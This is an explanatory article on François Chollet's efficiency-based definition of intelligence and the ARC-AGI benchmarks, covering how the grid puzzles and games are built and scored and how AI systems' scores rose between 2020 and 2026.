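- Scope: the set of tasks on which we want to compare systems.
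- *θ*: the level of skill that counts as solving a task.
- *ω*: the value we place on solving it. A measure of human-like intelligence gives no value to tasks that mean nothing to people.
- *C*: a curriculum, or one possible course of training, with probability Pr(*C*). The sum includes only the courses that bring the system up to *θ*, so a system that gets there half the time receives only part of the credit.
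- *P*, priors: the share of the solution that the system contains before training.
- *E*, experience: the useful new information the system receives in training, relative to the length of the solution.
- *GD*, generalisation difficulty: the share of the solution that is still missing after we take into account the starting system and the simplest program that does perfectly in training.

Chollet defines the last three using the lengths of computer programs. *H*(*S*) is the length of the shortest program that produces *S*, and *H*(*S* | *R*) is the length of the shortest program that produces *S* when it is given *R*. If *S* is the shortest solution to the task, *B* the shortest program that does perfectly in training, and *M*₀ the system at the start, then

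*P* = [*H*(*S*) − *H*(*S* | *M*₀)] / *H*(*S*)

*GD* = *H*(*S* | *B*, *M*₀) / *H*(*S*)

Experience is a sum over the steps of training. At each step the system *M*ₜ receives data *d*ₜ, and

*E* = Σ [*H*(*S* | *M*ₜ) − *H*(*S* | *M*ₜ, *d*ₜ)] / *H*(*S*)

If the system fails to absorb a piece of information, that information counts as experience again the next time it appears, so slow learners accumulate more experience than fast ones.

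Generalisation difficulty (*GD*) is the least familiar term. Chollet illustrates it with points on a line. Suppose the training data label −0.75 "false" and 0.15 "true". The simplest rule that fits is that positive numbers are true, but it fails if the test point is −0.1 and the correct label is "true". A longer program that stored both training points and copied the label of the nearer one would succeed. When the simplest program for the training data also passes the test, *GD* is zero and the task contributes nothing to the score.

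### An example with invented numbers

Suppose the shortest program that plays a certain new game well is 1,000 bits long. Two systems learn to play it well every time, and we set *ω* and *θ* to 1. The makers of system A expected games of this sort and built in 700 of the bits. Training supplies another 200, which leaves 100. System B starts with 100 bits and gets 300 from training, which leaves 600.

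| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | 1 | 1 |
| Priors, *P* | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Experience, *E* | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Generalisation difficulty, *GD* | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Intelligence on this task, *GD* / (*P* + *E*) | 0.11 | 1.5 |

A tournament would rank the two systems equal, but B's score under the formula is nearly 14 times A's. Suppose system C starts with as little as B but must see the same information ten times to learn it. Its experience is 3, so its score is 0.6 / 3.1, or about 0.19. Deep Blue resembles A, and a program that needs millions of practice games resembles C.

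### What nobody can compute

The scope, the value of each task and the skill threshold are choices, and anyone can estimate skill by testing. Priors, experience and generalisation difficulty are harder to measure because they all depend on *H*, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. No program can compute *H* for every possible output. A file compressor gives an upper limit on *H* but doesn't show how far below it the true value lies. Gurevich (2024) points out in *On a measure of intelligence* that no computable function stays within any fixed margin of *H* either.

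Even the exact values would depend on the programming language. Computer scientists usually ignore this because switching languages changes *H* by no more than a fixed amount. But that amount can be large, and adding it to both the numerator and denominator of *GD* can change the ratio greatly. In Gurevich's example, *GD* is 1/100 in one language. In another, where every program is a million bits longer, it is 1,000,001/1,000,100, or almost 1, so the same task goes from nearly trivial to nearly as hard as possible. Gurevich accepts that we could in principle agree on one carefully chosen language, but he sees the mathematics as inspiration for Chollet's approach, not its foundation.

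The formula also leaves out computation. A system that tries a billion candidate rules against three examples can score as well as one that finds the right rule immediately, because both have used the same information. Chollet lists efficiency in computation, time, energy and risk as measures that others might add. He left them out because he thought efficiency with information was the most useful focus for AI researchers in 2019.

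### How ARC follows from the definition

Since nobody can measure priors and experience, Chollet tried to make them the same for everyone. If all test-takers start with similar knowledge, see the same few examples and face rules that nobody prepared them for, then differences in skill should mostly reflect differences in intelligence.

To equalise priors, he restricted the puzzles to core knowledge, a small stock of notions that the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke and others believe people have from birth or soon after. It has four parts:

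- Objects hold together, continue to exist when something hides them, and affect each other by touching.
- Some things are agents that pursue goals.
- Small quantities can be counted, compared, added and subtracted.
- Space has distances, directions, insides and outsides.

In ARC, objects may appear behind other objects or under scattered "noise", and a line may bounce off an obstacle. Quantities stay below about ten. Many puzzles involve symmetry, rotation or enlargement. The puzzles contain no words, arrows or pictures of real things. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* explains that a puzzle in written English would put people who don't know English at a disadvantage, along with any AI not trained on a large amount of text.

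Each task comes with a fixed set of examples, 3.3 pairs on average, to equalise solvers' experience. The grids have up to ten colours and range from a single cell to 30 by 30, with a median size of about 9 by 10. A solver has three attempts at each test grid and learns only whether an attempt was right. The final score is the share of tasks solved.

Chollet put 200 of the original 1,000 tasks in a private test set so that they would be new to developers as well as to their systems. Another 400 were for training and 400 for public testing. People made most of the tasks by hand, because Chollet worried that developers could work out how a task-generating program operated and solve all its tasks at once.

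### A small task, cell by cell

In *The biggest mistake in AI research*, Hackett describes an ARC task with pink L-shapes of three cells each. The grids below are invented but follow the same rule. P stands for pink, Y for yellow and a dot for an empty cell.

| Example 1, before | Example 1, after | Example 2, before | Example 2, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| P P · | P P · | · P · | Y P · |
| P · · | P Y · | P P · | P P · |
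| · · · | · · · | · · · | · · · |

Example 1 fits the rule "colour the middle cell yellow", but Example 2 doesn't, because its middle cell stays pink. Both examples fit the rule "wherever three cells of a two-by-two block are pink, colour the fourth yellow, and copy everything else". The solver then gets a larger grid.

| Row | Test grid | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | P · · · · | P Y · · · |
| 2 | P P · · · | P P · · · |
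| 3 | · · · P P | · · · P P |
| 4 | · · · · P | · · · Y P |

The six pink cells stay pink. In row 1, the second cell has pink cells to its left, below it and diagonally below to the left, so it completes a block and turns yellow. The other three empty cells in the row belong to blocks with at most one pink cell and stay empty. The last two cells of row 2 sit above a pair of pink cells and the first two cells of row 3 sit below another pair, but two pink cells are not enough, so all four stay empty. In row 4, the fourth cell has pink cells above it, to its right and diagonally between them, so it turns yellow. The answer has 6 pink cells, 2 yellow and 12 empty.

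The solver needed to see touching cells as one object and to know what a square is, and both are core knowledge. The test also went slightly beyond the examples, so a program that completed only one L would solve both examples but fail the test.

### Why the methods that won at Go were expected to fail

AlphaGo and its successors depended on several things that ARC takes away.

| In Go | In ARC |
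|---|---|
| The program has the rules, so it can look ahead | Finding the rule is the task |
| Every game ends in a result to learn from | The solver gets a yes or no on three attempts |
| Self-play supplies millions of practice games | Each task has about three examples, and people write new tasks by hand |
| Practice and match have the same rules | Every task has a different rule |

Because the test tasks are secret, developers also can't build in expert knowledge of them, as Deep Blue's makers did for chess. In 2019 Chollet wrote that no existing machine-learning technique, including deep learning (training large neural networks), seemed able to make real progress on ARC.

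Chollet thought search could work. A solver can check a possible rule against the example pairs any number of times without using up an attempt. He suggested writing a small programming language for core knowledge, with operations such as finding objects or reflecting shapes. A computer would then generate many short programs, keep those that turned every "before" into its "after", and submit the answers from the three most promising. He thought creating the language was the hard part and would be critical to progress towards general AI.

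Hackett argues that the test's weak point was its reliance on secrecy. Developers need to know roughly what the tasks are like to build a solver, but that knowledge also lets them guess what the hidden tasks contain and prepare for them. The 800 public tasks and the published list of core knowledge revealed a great deal, and by 2024 leading entrants were training on large numbers of artificial ARC puzzles. Language models make the problem worse, since their training text includes much that people have written about puzzles and intelligence tests. Hackett concludes that there may be no safe amount to reveal. That is too strong as a general claim, because developers can guess a puzzle's style without guessing its rule. But these disclosures do mean that the test never guaranteed equal experience, which its comparison depends on.

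### Efficiency or achievement

A system that could already do everything would score close to zero on Chollet's formula, since it would have nothing left to learn. He accepts this, because he credits built-in skill to the developers. He also accepts that skill is the right thing to measure when we only want the task done.

Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, objects that the definition implies people become less intelligent as they age, because children learn better than adults. This is less damaging than it sounds, since children don't learn everything faster and psychologists are familiar with the idea that fluid intelligence can decline while knowledge grows. But the definition does leave out good judgement based on experience, which is part of what we ordinarily mean by intelligence.

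Chen also notes that learning curves can cross. One student may quickly reach 90% and then slow down, while another starts slowly and overtakes the first. The formula handles this by fixing a skill threshold, but which student counts as more intelligent may then depend on the threshold, and Chollet calls the choice of threshold subjective.

Gurevich reports that Leslie Valiant, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, asked the more basic question of what real-world phenomenon the model corresponds to. Chollet's paper makes no claim to a "one true" definition and offers this one as a guide for research. That answers the objection that he defines the word incorrectly, but it means the definition has to be judged by whether it leads researchers to better systems.

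### Legg and Hutter's rival formula

Twelve years before ARC, Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, defined intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula is

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

Here *π* is the agent, *V* is the total reward it can expect in environment *μ*, and *K* is the length of the shortest program that describes that environment. The sum covers every environment a computer could simulate. An environment with a 10-bit description gets a weight of about one in a thousand, and one with a 20-bit description about one in a million, so simple environments count most.

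This formula can't be computed either. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) calls it a theoretical definition unsuitable for directly evaluating real agents. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Legg and Hutter's use of Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, to justify the weights.

Both formulas would give a low score to a program that can only play Go, but they differ on a system whose makers have built in good strategies for many environments. Legg and Hutter's formula counts only rewards, so it gives the system a high score. Chollet's gives it a low score because the system learned so little of its skill itself. When discussing whether a child is as intelligent as an adult, Legg and Hutter come close to Chollet's view. They write that dealing with a hard problem immediately is a matter of experience,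 and that intelligence seems to be the ability to learn as quickly as the problem allows. But their formula has no term for what the agent knew at the start.

### Does core knowledge favour people?

Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that would work for dogs, flies and robots as well as people. A test based on what human infants know clearly doesn't meet that goal. Chollet replies that a human frame of reference is "not only legitimate, it is necessary". He cites the No Free Lunch theorem, a mathematical result showing that all problem-solving methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. Any learner, including a person, is therefore good only at some range of problems. People are very good at finding short routes between points on a map but poor at finding the longest one, and they can hardly handle four-dimensional shapes. He argues that if every test has to favour some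 tasks, it makes sense to choose the ones people care about.

This justifies comparing machines with people, but not assuming that they start with the same knowledge. A machine without core knowledge is at a disadvantage, and Chollet says its developers should build that knowledge in. He also writes in the paper that systems with more extensive priors than the test assumes should not take it. Language models start with far more than core knowledge. Much of the extra knowledge is irrelevant to coloured grids, and the formula hardly penalises irrelevant knowledge, but nobody knows how much is relevant. On a strict reading of the 2019 rules, a language model's ARC score therefore measures its skill but does not show how intelligent it is.

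### A thin sample of tasks

According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares several definitions of artificial general intelligence, the sharpest criticism of Chollet's approach is that ARC may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle and not general intelligence. Defenders answer that the puzzles are varied and easy for people, so a machine that fails them must have a real gap in its abilities. That is a good reason to take failure seriously, but it doesn't show what a machine that passes can do elsewhere.

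Chollet expected a machine that solved ARC at a human level to be useful across a wide range of human tasks. In support, he noted that people's scores on similar intelligence tests predict how well they do at other things. But he had also argued that this kind of inference from people to machines fails for chess, and the same caution applies to ARC. He called his expectations highly speculative, compared them with the failed hopes for chess, and listed among the test's weaknesses the lack of evidence that ARC scores predict anything else.

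Chollet also suggested tests that would fit his definition more closely than ARC does. In one, a solver could keep asking for new examples of a task, and its score would depend on how much feedback it needed before it was reliably right. Another would measure how much practice a program trained on one game needed to learn unfamiliar variants of it. ARC only marks answers right or wrong on a fixed set of tasks, and Chollet warned that its 1,000 tasks might overlap enough to allow shortcuts. He planned public competitions to find out, and expected competitors to find any shortcut quickly.

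## How AI systems solved the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

The first public competition, in 2020, showed that entrants could solve a good part of the test with a shortcut, which was to have a computer try huge numbers of simple programs. Most later solvers also propose answers and check them against the examples, but they use neural networks to propose them. Between early 2024 and late 2026, such systems raised the best score on ARC-AGI-1 from about a third to 98.5%.

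### Public, semi-private and private tasks

How much a score shows depends partly on who has seen the tasks.

| Set | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Who sees the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public evaluation | 400 tasks | 120 tasks | Everyone |
| Semi-private | 100 tasks | 120 tasks | ARC Prize, and companies whose models it tests over the internet |
| Private | 100 tasks | 120 tasks | ARC Prize only |

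According to the *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026), the "public leaderboard" for the ARC-AGI-2 contests shows scores on the semi-private tasks, not the public ones. The leaderboard is on Kaggle, the website that hosts the competitions. ARC Prize also uses semi-private tasks to test commercial models, so the scores below for those models, and for systems built on them, are from semi-private tasks unless the text says otherwise.

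Scores on the public tasks are the weakest evidence, because developers can study those tasks while they build a solver. In ARC-AGI-1, the public tasks also seem to have been easier than the semi-private ones. ARC Prize (2024) lists one system that scored 62.8% on the public tasks and 47.5% on the semi-private tasks.

### Searching through hand-written operations

The 2020 winner, Icecuber, scored 20% on the private tasks. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the successful entries used some form of brute-force program search. As in the method Chollet had suggested, programmers wrote the basic operations, such as cropping the grid to its largest object or filling an enclosed area, and the computer tried every sequence of them up to some length. With 100 operations there are a million sequences of three steps, which a computer can try quickly, but a trillion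 sequences of six.

Different entries solved different puzzles, and together they solved 49% of the private tasks. The rest went unsolved for years. Language models grew more than 10,000-fold between 2020 and early 2024, but the best ARC score by any program reached only about 34%. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 5% when it had to produce the answer grid directly.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI researcher, scored 43% with GPT-4o in 2024 by having it write many Python programs for each puzzle and keeping those that reproduced the examples. This was still program search, but a model trained on a lot of code proposes far better programs than blind enumeration does.

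### Training on the puzzle itself

A team called the ARChitects won the 2024 competition with 53.5% on the private tasks. They used test-time training, adjusting a model's weights on the examples in each puzzle before solving it. Another team, MindsAI, scored 55.5% with a related method but did not publish its code, so it could not win.

Akyürek and colleagues, whose paper won second prize that year, tested a way to train a model on a puzzle with only three example pairs. The program treats one pair as the test and gives the model the other two as examples. Doing this with each pair in turn makes three practice puzzles with known answers. Rotating and reflecting each one gives eight versions, or 24 puzzles in all, and swapping colours gives many more.

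*Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026) describes how the ARChitects' system chooses an answer after this training. The model writes the grid as text and gives a probability to each possible next piece. The program explores many grids and abandons any whose overall probability falls below a cut-off. With a cut-off of 10%, at most ten complete grids can survive, because the probabilities of all grids add up to 1. The program then shows the model the same puzzle rotated, reflected or recoloured, and prefers the candidate that stays probable in every version, because the model's mistakes often change between versions while the right answer remains right.

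Systems that write programs and systems that draw the grid directly tend to solve different puzzles, so several teams combined them.

### o3 and the falling price of a solution

Weeks after the 2024 competition ended, OpenAI had ARC Prize test a preview of o3, an early reasoning model. Before it answers, a reasoning model can propose a rule, check it against the examples, find an error and try another. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* gives o3's scores as 75.7% with limited computing and 87.5% with much more. In the higher-compute test, o3 made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle.

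ARC Prize wrote that computation alone could not explain these results, and called o3 a genuine breakthrough in adapting to new tasks. The figures support this, since the high-compute setting used about 172 times as much computing as the low-compute setting but scored only 12 points higher, and the low-compute setting had already beaten the ARChitects by about 20 points.

Running o3 was still extremely expensive. Willison, in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, noted that the cheaper setting scored 82.8% on the 400 public tasks and cost $6,677. That is about $17 a task, but Chollet and colleagues later put the cost at about $200 a task for the cheaper setting and about $20,000 a task for the expensive one. OpenAI later released a different version of o3, which scored 53% at its medium setting.

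Cheaper systems soon caught up with o3. In 2025 a program by Eric Pang scored 77.1% for an estimated $2.56 a task, according to *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026). That was about an eightieth of what o3 had cost for a similar score. In December 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5%, more than o3 had scored at $20,000.

ARC Prize's *Results* shows that by August 2026 Qwen3.8-27B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba that anyone can download, had matched o3's 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1. Nguyen and Trinh report that it cost $0.45 a task on ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles are harder. If it cost no more than that on ARC-AGI-1, the price of an 87.5% score fell more than 40,000-fold in 20 months.

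### What ARC-AGI-2 changed

Chollet and his colleagues had started work on ARC-AGI-2 in late 2021, because they saw several faults in ARC-AGI-1. Brute-force search could solve too many of the puzzles. The sets of puzzles differed in difficulty, and strong human solvers found nearly all the puzzles easy.

The private tasks had also been in use for too long. Four competitions used the same 100 tasks, and entrants received about 10,000 scores on them. Each score reveals a little about the hidden tasks, because a change that raises a program's score probably helps with some of them. After thousands of such trials, programs may do better on those 100 tasks than on new puzzles.

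For ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, the designers looked for pairs of tasks that a single program could solve and removed the overlap. They also tested the tasks on members of the public, then divided the tasks into public, semi-private and private sets so that people's average accuracy differed by no more than one percentage point between sets.

ARC-AGI-2 kept the same format, but its puzzles usually combine several rules. In one, the solver must cut out a framed rectangle, resize the coloured objects and fit each into a hole of the same shape. Other puzzles apply a rule repeatedly, so the position of each object depends on where the last one went. In some, a detail of the grid determines how the rule applies, or the examples give a meaning to symbols that appear nowhere else. Combining rules makes blind search much harder. With 100 possible operations at each step, a six-step puzzle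 has a million times as many sequences to try as a three-step one.

Chollet and colleagues compared scores on the semi-private tasks of both versions in May 2025.

| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| ARChitects (2024) | 56.0% | 2.5% |
| o3, medium setting | 53.0% | 3.0% |
| o3-mini, high setting | 34.5% | 3.0% |
| Icecuber (2020) | 17.0% | 1.6% |

Systems that solved half of ARC-AGI-1 scored below 5% on ARC-AGI-2, a level that "ARC-AGI-2: A New Challenge for Frontier AI Reasoning Systems" treats as noise. They could therefore solve almost none of the newer puzzles, although both versions use the same core knowledge. Their success on ARC-AGI-1 had depended heavily on its rules being simple.

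### Proposing, checking and revising

The next large gains came from what ARC Prize calls refinement loops. A language model proposes several rules for a puzzle. Software applies each rule to the example "before" grids and compares the results with the "after" grids. The model then receives its best attempts and their errors, and proposes improved versions. The loop repeats until a rule reproduces every "after" grid, and the system then applies that rule to the test grid.

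Pang's program writes its rules in Python and saves useful pieces of code in a library for later puzzles. Jeremy Berman also started with Python but switched to rules in plain English. With xAI's Grok 4 as the model, Berman's program scored 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2, and Pang's scored 26.0% on ARC-AGI-2.

The company Poetiq built a loop in which the model writes code for each puzzle, and the system runs and checks the code, fixes errors and combines several independent runs, as The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* describes. With Google's Gemini 3 Pro, this raised the score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%, but *ARC Prize 2025* reports that the cost rose from $0.81 to $31 a task.

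Reasoning models do much the same thing in the text they generate. On one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens (words or pieces of words), while Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer, used 138,000. In some passages of their transcripts, these models reject a rule because it breaks a condition of the puzzle, then look for another.

Chollet had pointed out that solvers can check a rule against the examples without using up any of their attempts at the test grid. They now get two attempts instead of three. But a rule can pass this check and still be wrong, like the program for the earlier L-shape puzzle that could complete only a single L.

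### General-purpose models in 2026

For a short time Poetiq's loop was well ahead of any commercial model used on its own. At the start of December 2025 the best such model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2 at $2.20 a task. By June 2026 Claude Fable 5 scored 89.2%, and in November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 reached 95.8%, along with 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1. These gains are harder to explain because ARC Prize (2025) had already suspected that the companies' training data included ARC puzzles.

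Ten entries have scored exactly 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1. On 100 tasks, that means losing credit for one and a half, which is possible because some tasks have more than one test grid. The models may all be failing the same one or two puzzles, perhaps because those puzzles are ambiguous or contain a mistake.

ARC-AGI-2 still separates models below the very top. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and the October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash both scored 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1, but on ARC-AGI-2 Kimi scored 60.4% and DeepSeek scored 78.1%.

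### Solvers that run offline

Competition entries have to run without an internet connection, so they can't use commercial models. In 2026 each entry had four modest graphics processors and 12 hours to solve 240 hidden tasks, an average of three minutes a task.

NVARC, a team from NVIDIA, won in 2025 by scoring 24.03% on the private tasks at a cost of about $0.20 per task. Its main model had 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), which is small for a language model. The team trained it on 3.26 million puzzle samples, most of them computer-generated, then used test-time training as the ARChitects had. The ARChitects came second with 16.53%. Their new model filled in the grid in any order and went back over its answer, instead of writing the cells one after another.

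A year later the best entries scored more than three times as high, partly because much better open models had appeared. Nguyen and Trinh tried to get the highest scores they could from three models within the 2026 limits. All their scores are on the semi-private tasks.

| Model | Main changes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| NVARC's model | More training on 1,920 real ARC tasks, better use of the four processors | 33.06% |
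| Qwen3.8-27B | Training on its own correct solutions, a program to check each answer, stricter use of time | 44.03% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Removal of less useful parts of the network, a tool for checking programs | 56.67% |

The researchers also generated 95,993 artificial tasks from 12,000 rules, but training on them was no better than training on real tasks. For Qwen3.8-27B, most of the gain came from how the researchers managed the run. The processors could produce about 62,000 tokens for each test grid, enough for one long attempt but not two, so the researchers started a long first attempt at every grid before starting any second attempt.

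Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, got much further with Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, scoring 87.22% on the competition's public leaderboard, which uses semi-private tasks. Several copies of the model work on a puzzle as agents, writing and testing programs in separate workspaces. A refiner step inspects their solutions and revises the proposed grids.

Much of Frieder's work went into fitting this system onto the hardware. The model's layers are divided into many "experts", and only a few of these are active for each token, so Frieder could delete some of them. He stored the rest at only three bits per weight, then trained the compressed model to imitate the original. A small second model drafts the next few tokens and the large one checks them, which is faster than producing them one at a time. One of the two final entries also used weights trained by reinforcement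 learning, a method that rewards a model for successful attempts.

Frieder concludes that no single component explains the result. The 30-point gap between his system and Nguyen and Trinh's fits this conclusion, since both used the same open model on the same hardware. But the systems differ in too many ways to show which differences mattered.

ARC Prize announced the final results on 4 December 2026. Yi-Chia Chen, who entered as Fields Model, won with 91.25% on the private tasks, and Tufa Labs came second. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) calls Chen's win the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize. Faisal puts Chen's winnings at about $450,000, including prizes for papers, and credits the year's progress to symbolic reasoning and methods that adapt to each task.

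Chen's score is slightly below GPT-6.2's, but it is better protected against leaks, because no outside company had received the private tasks and the program ran offline. It also counts against a forecast made a year earlier in *ARC Prize 2025*, that reaching 85% was mainly a matter of engineering but doing so efficiently would take new science. Four teams then reached 85% on modest hardware, and Frieder's near-85% methods, at least, were mostly careful engineering on top of a better open model.

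### Small networks trained from scratch

Some researchers have tried to solve the puzzles without a language model at all. The Tiny Recursive Model, by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, has only 7 million parameters. It starts with a rough answer *y* and a set of working notes *z*, which are lists of numbers, and improves both. If *x* is the puzzle and *f* the network, each round consists of

*z* ← *f*(*x*, *y*, *z*), repeated several times

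*y* ← *f*(*y*, *z*)

After up to 16 rounds, the model gives *y* as its answer. It scored 45% on the public tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on those of ARC-AGI-2. A revised version in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) raised these scores to 50.0% and 8.3%.

CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, is smaller still, with 76,000 parameters, and trains only on the puzzle it is solving. It searches for the shortest description of the puzzle, counting both the information in the network and the corrections needed to make its output match the known grids. A short description has to use what the examples have in common, which is usually the rule, so the same network can often fill in the missing grid. Chollet's formula also relies on shortest descriptions, which no program can compute in general. CompressARC instead uses the shortest one that training finds in about 20 minutes on a home graphics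 card. It solved 20% of the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks.

Others have concentrated on solving the puzzles with little money or computing time. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch on the public puzzles, with the test answers hidden. Training took an hour and a half, and the whole run cost 67 cents. The 150-million-parameter model in *BDH-CQ* (2026) scored 29.5% on the same public tasks, using less than a second of processor time per task.

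In the 2026 competition, a network with 76 million parameters, also trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-2. That was higher than the score of any 2025 entry, and the network was about a fiftieth the size of NVARC's.

These results show that a solver can work out many of the rules without training on internet text. They also come closer to the conditions Chollet wanted, since the networks start with little knowledge and we know exactly what they trained on. But the networks learn slowly. The Tiny Recursive Model and its revised version each trained for 100,000 epochs, or passes through the training data, and Chollet's formula penalizes a system again for information it failed to absorb the first time.

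### A solver without neural networks

AlexNot is the closest of the recent solvers to what Chollet proposed in 2019, a search for short programs written in a language of core knowledge. Case and Danger built it without a neural network and describe it in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. It keeps a population of candidate programs, changes them and favours those that represent the examples most compactly. Hand-written pattern-matchers for patterns such as movement and counting guide which changes it tries. A person can read every step of the resulting program.

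AlexNot scored 13.33% on the public tasks of ARC-AGI-2, at a cost of $0.000035 per task. Icecuber's search had scored 1.6% on the semi-private tasks, so guiding the search seems to help considerably, even allowing for the different task sets. Case and Danger compare AlexNot with the top three entries of 2025, the third of which scored 12.64%. The comparison favors AlexNot, because those entries were scored on private tasks, while AlexNot's makers could look at the public ones.

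AlexNot can finish all 240 competition tasks in under five minutes, which leaves the rest of the 12 hours allowed for another solver. Combined with NVARC's solver, it scored 31.53% on the semi-private tasks, and Case and Danger take this as evidence that neural and symbolic methods work better together than apart. This evidence is weak. Nguyen and Trinh found that NVARC's released model averages 28.96% on the same tasks without AlexNot, and that scores from identical runs have a standard deviation of 1.94 points, so the combined system's 2.6-point lead could be partly chance.

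## ARC-AGI-3, a test made of games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small video games in which the player has to look for evidence, whereas a grid puzzle gives the solver all of it at once. This return to games is compatible with most of the complaints made about chess over the decades, which were about games that programmers could prepare for. Researchers had been trying to remove that advantage since the early 1990s.

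### Games that no program has seen

In 1992 the computer scientist Barney Pell proposed a contest called Metagame. He objected that in computer chess, people did the interesting work of analysing the game and the program only applied their analysis. In Metagame, a generator would produce the rules of a new chess-like game, and programs would have to play it without further help from their makers. Pell's program, Metagamer, took the rules as input and built an evaluation function from general ideas, such as how freely each piece could move.

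Michael Genesereth's group at Stanford University started a similar yearly competition in 2005, called general game playing. Each program received the rules of a game in a formal language, had a short time to study them and then played. Within a few years the winning programs relied on Monte Carlo tree search. Its random playouts need no knowledge of strategy, so one program could play almost any game, but only because it had the exact rules. The General Video Game AI competition, which began in 2014, gave programs no written rules, but in its main track they could try out moves in a simulator before making them.

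Language models can read rules in plain English, so researchers can test them on games nobody has played before. In *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games* (2025), a language model invented two-player games, and researchers trained an opponent for each one by self-play. Ordinary language models won 7% to 9% of their games against these opponents, and reasoning models won 31% to 36%. New commercial games are a rougher test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that its model GPT-5.6 Sol beat a daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, which came out after the model's training data ended. But the game is a sequel, and the model could have read a lot about the original.

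Tests on unseen games address two of the complaints about chess programs. A program that can play only one game does badly, and nobody can run millions of practice games in advance. Like chess, these games are convenient for testing because they have a definite end and a record of every move. The tests don't settle the complaint about method, because a machine can still win in a way that no person would.

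### How the games work

*ARC-AGI-3* describes a screen of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. A player can use at most five keys, an undo button and clicks on cells, and many games use only some of these. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help.

In a public game with the code name ls20, the player moves around a map and has to deliver a symbol to a matching object after the symbol has gone through several changes. In another, vc33, the player raises and lowers the volumes of objects until they reach the right heights. The player learns none of this in advance. Even the games' ordinary names are secret, because a name might give away the goal.

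Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy and shows the player how the controls work. Later levels combine what the player has learned, and the designers were not allowed to make a level harder just by making it bigger. As in the earlier versions, the games assume only core knowledge, so colours don't carry everyday meanings such as green for "go".

The designers also needed the games to differ from each other. They considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half the combined length of two separate programs.

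Another problem appeared in the summer of 2025, when a slightly improved form of random play won a trial with three public and three hidden games. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025), the winner, StochasticGoose from the research company Tufa Labs, scored 12.58%. Its small neural network learned to predict which actions would change the picture, and the program preferred those. In the game vc33, it clicked nearly 350 times without result before it learned what was clickable. It completed 18 levels in all, using 255,964 actions.

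For the full version, the designers therefore ran random players on every game for up to a million steps and rejected levels that a random player would solve more than once in 10,000 tries. They made an exception for opening levels, such as the first level of ls20, which random play wins once in 355 tries.

ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games, 25 of which are public. ARC Prize uses 55 of the others to test commercial models and keeps the last 55 for its competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and deliberately share few mechanisms with them. In ARC-AGI-2, the public tasks were representative of the private ones, so a developer could generate huge numbers of similar puzzles and train on them. Training on imitations of the 25 public games should help much less with the other 110.

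### Scoring by the number of actions

The designers set the pass mark in advance. To beat ARC-AGI-3, a system has to match people's action efficiency, averaged across private games it has never seen before. The score counts only actions that affect the game, so a model can reason for an hour before each one without lowering its score.

If a typical successful first-time player needed *h* actions to complete a level and the machine needed *a*, the machine's score for that level is

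*S* = min(1.15, *h* / *a*)²

A level that the machine fails to complete scores zero. Because the ratio of human actions to machine actions is squared, a machine that takes twice as many actions as people gets 25% for the level rather than 50%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. To save money, ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level, which lowers its score for that level by at most 4 percentage points.

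The score for a game is a weighted average of its level scores, in which level 1 counts once, level 2 twice and so on. Suppose a machine matches people on the first three levels of a five-level game, needs twice as many actions on the fourth and fails the fifth. The first three levels together carry 40% of the weight, the fourth about 27% and the fifth about 33%.

| Level | Weight | Actions compared with people | Level score | Weight × score |
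|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Same | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | Same | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | Same | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | Twice as many | 0.25 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | Not completed | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 15 | | | 7 |

The machine scores 7/15, or about 47%. A second limit stops it from making up for unfinished levels by using very few actions on the early ones. If it completes four of the five levels, it can get at most 10/15 for the game. The final result is the average score over all the games.

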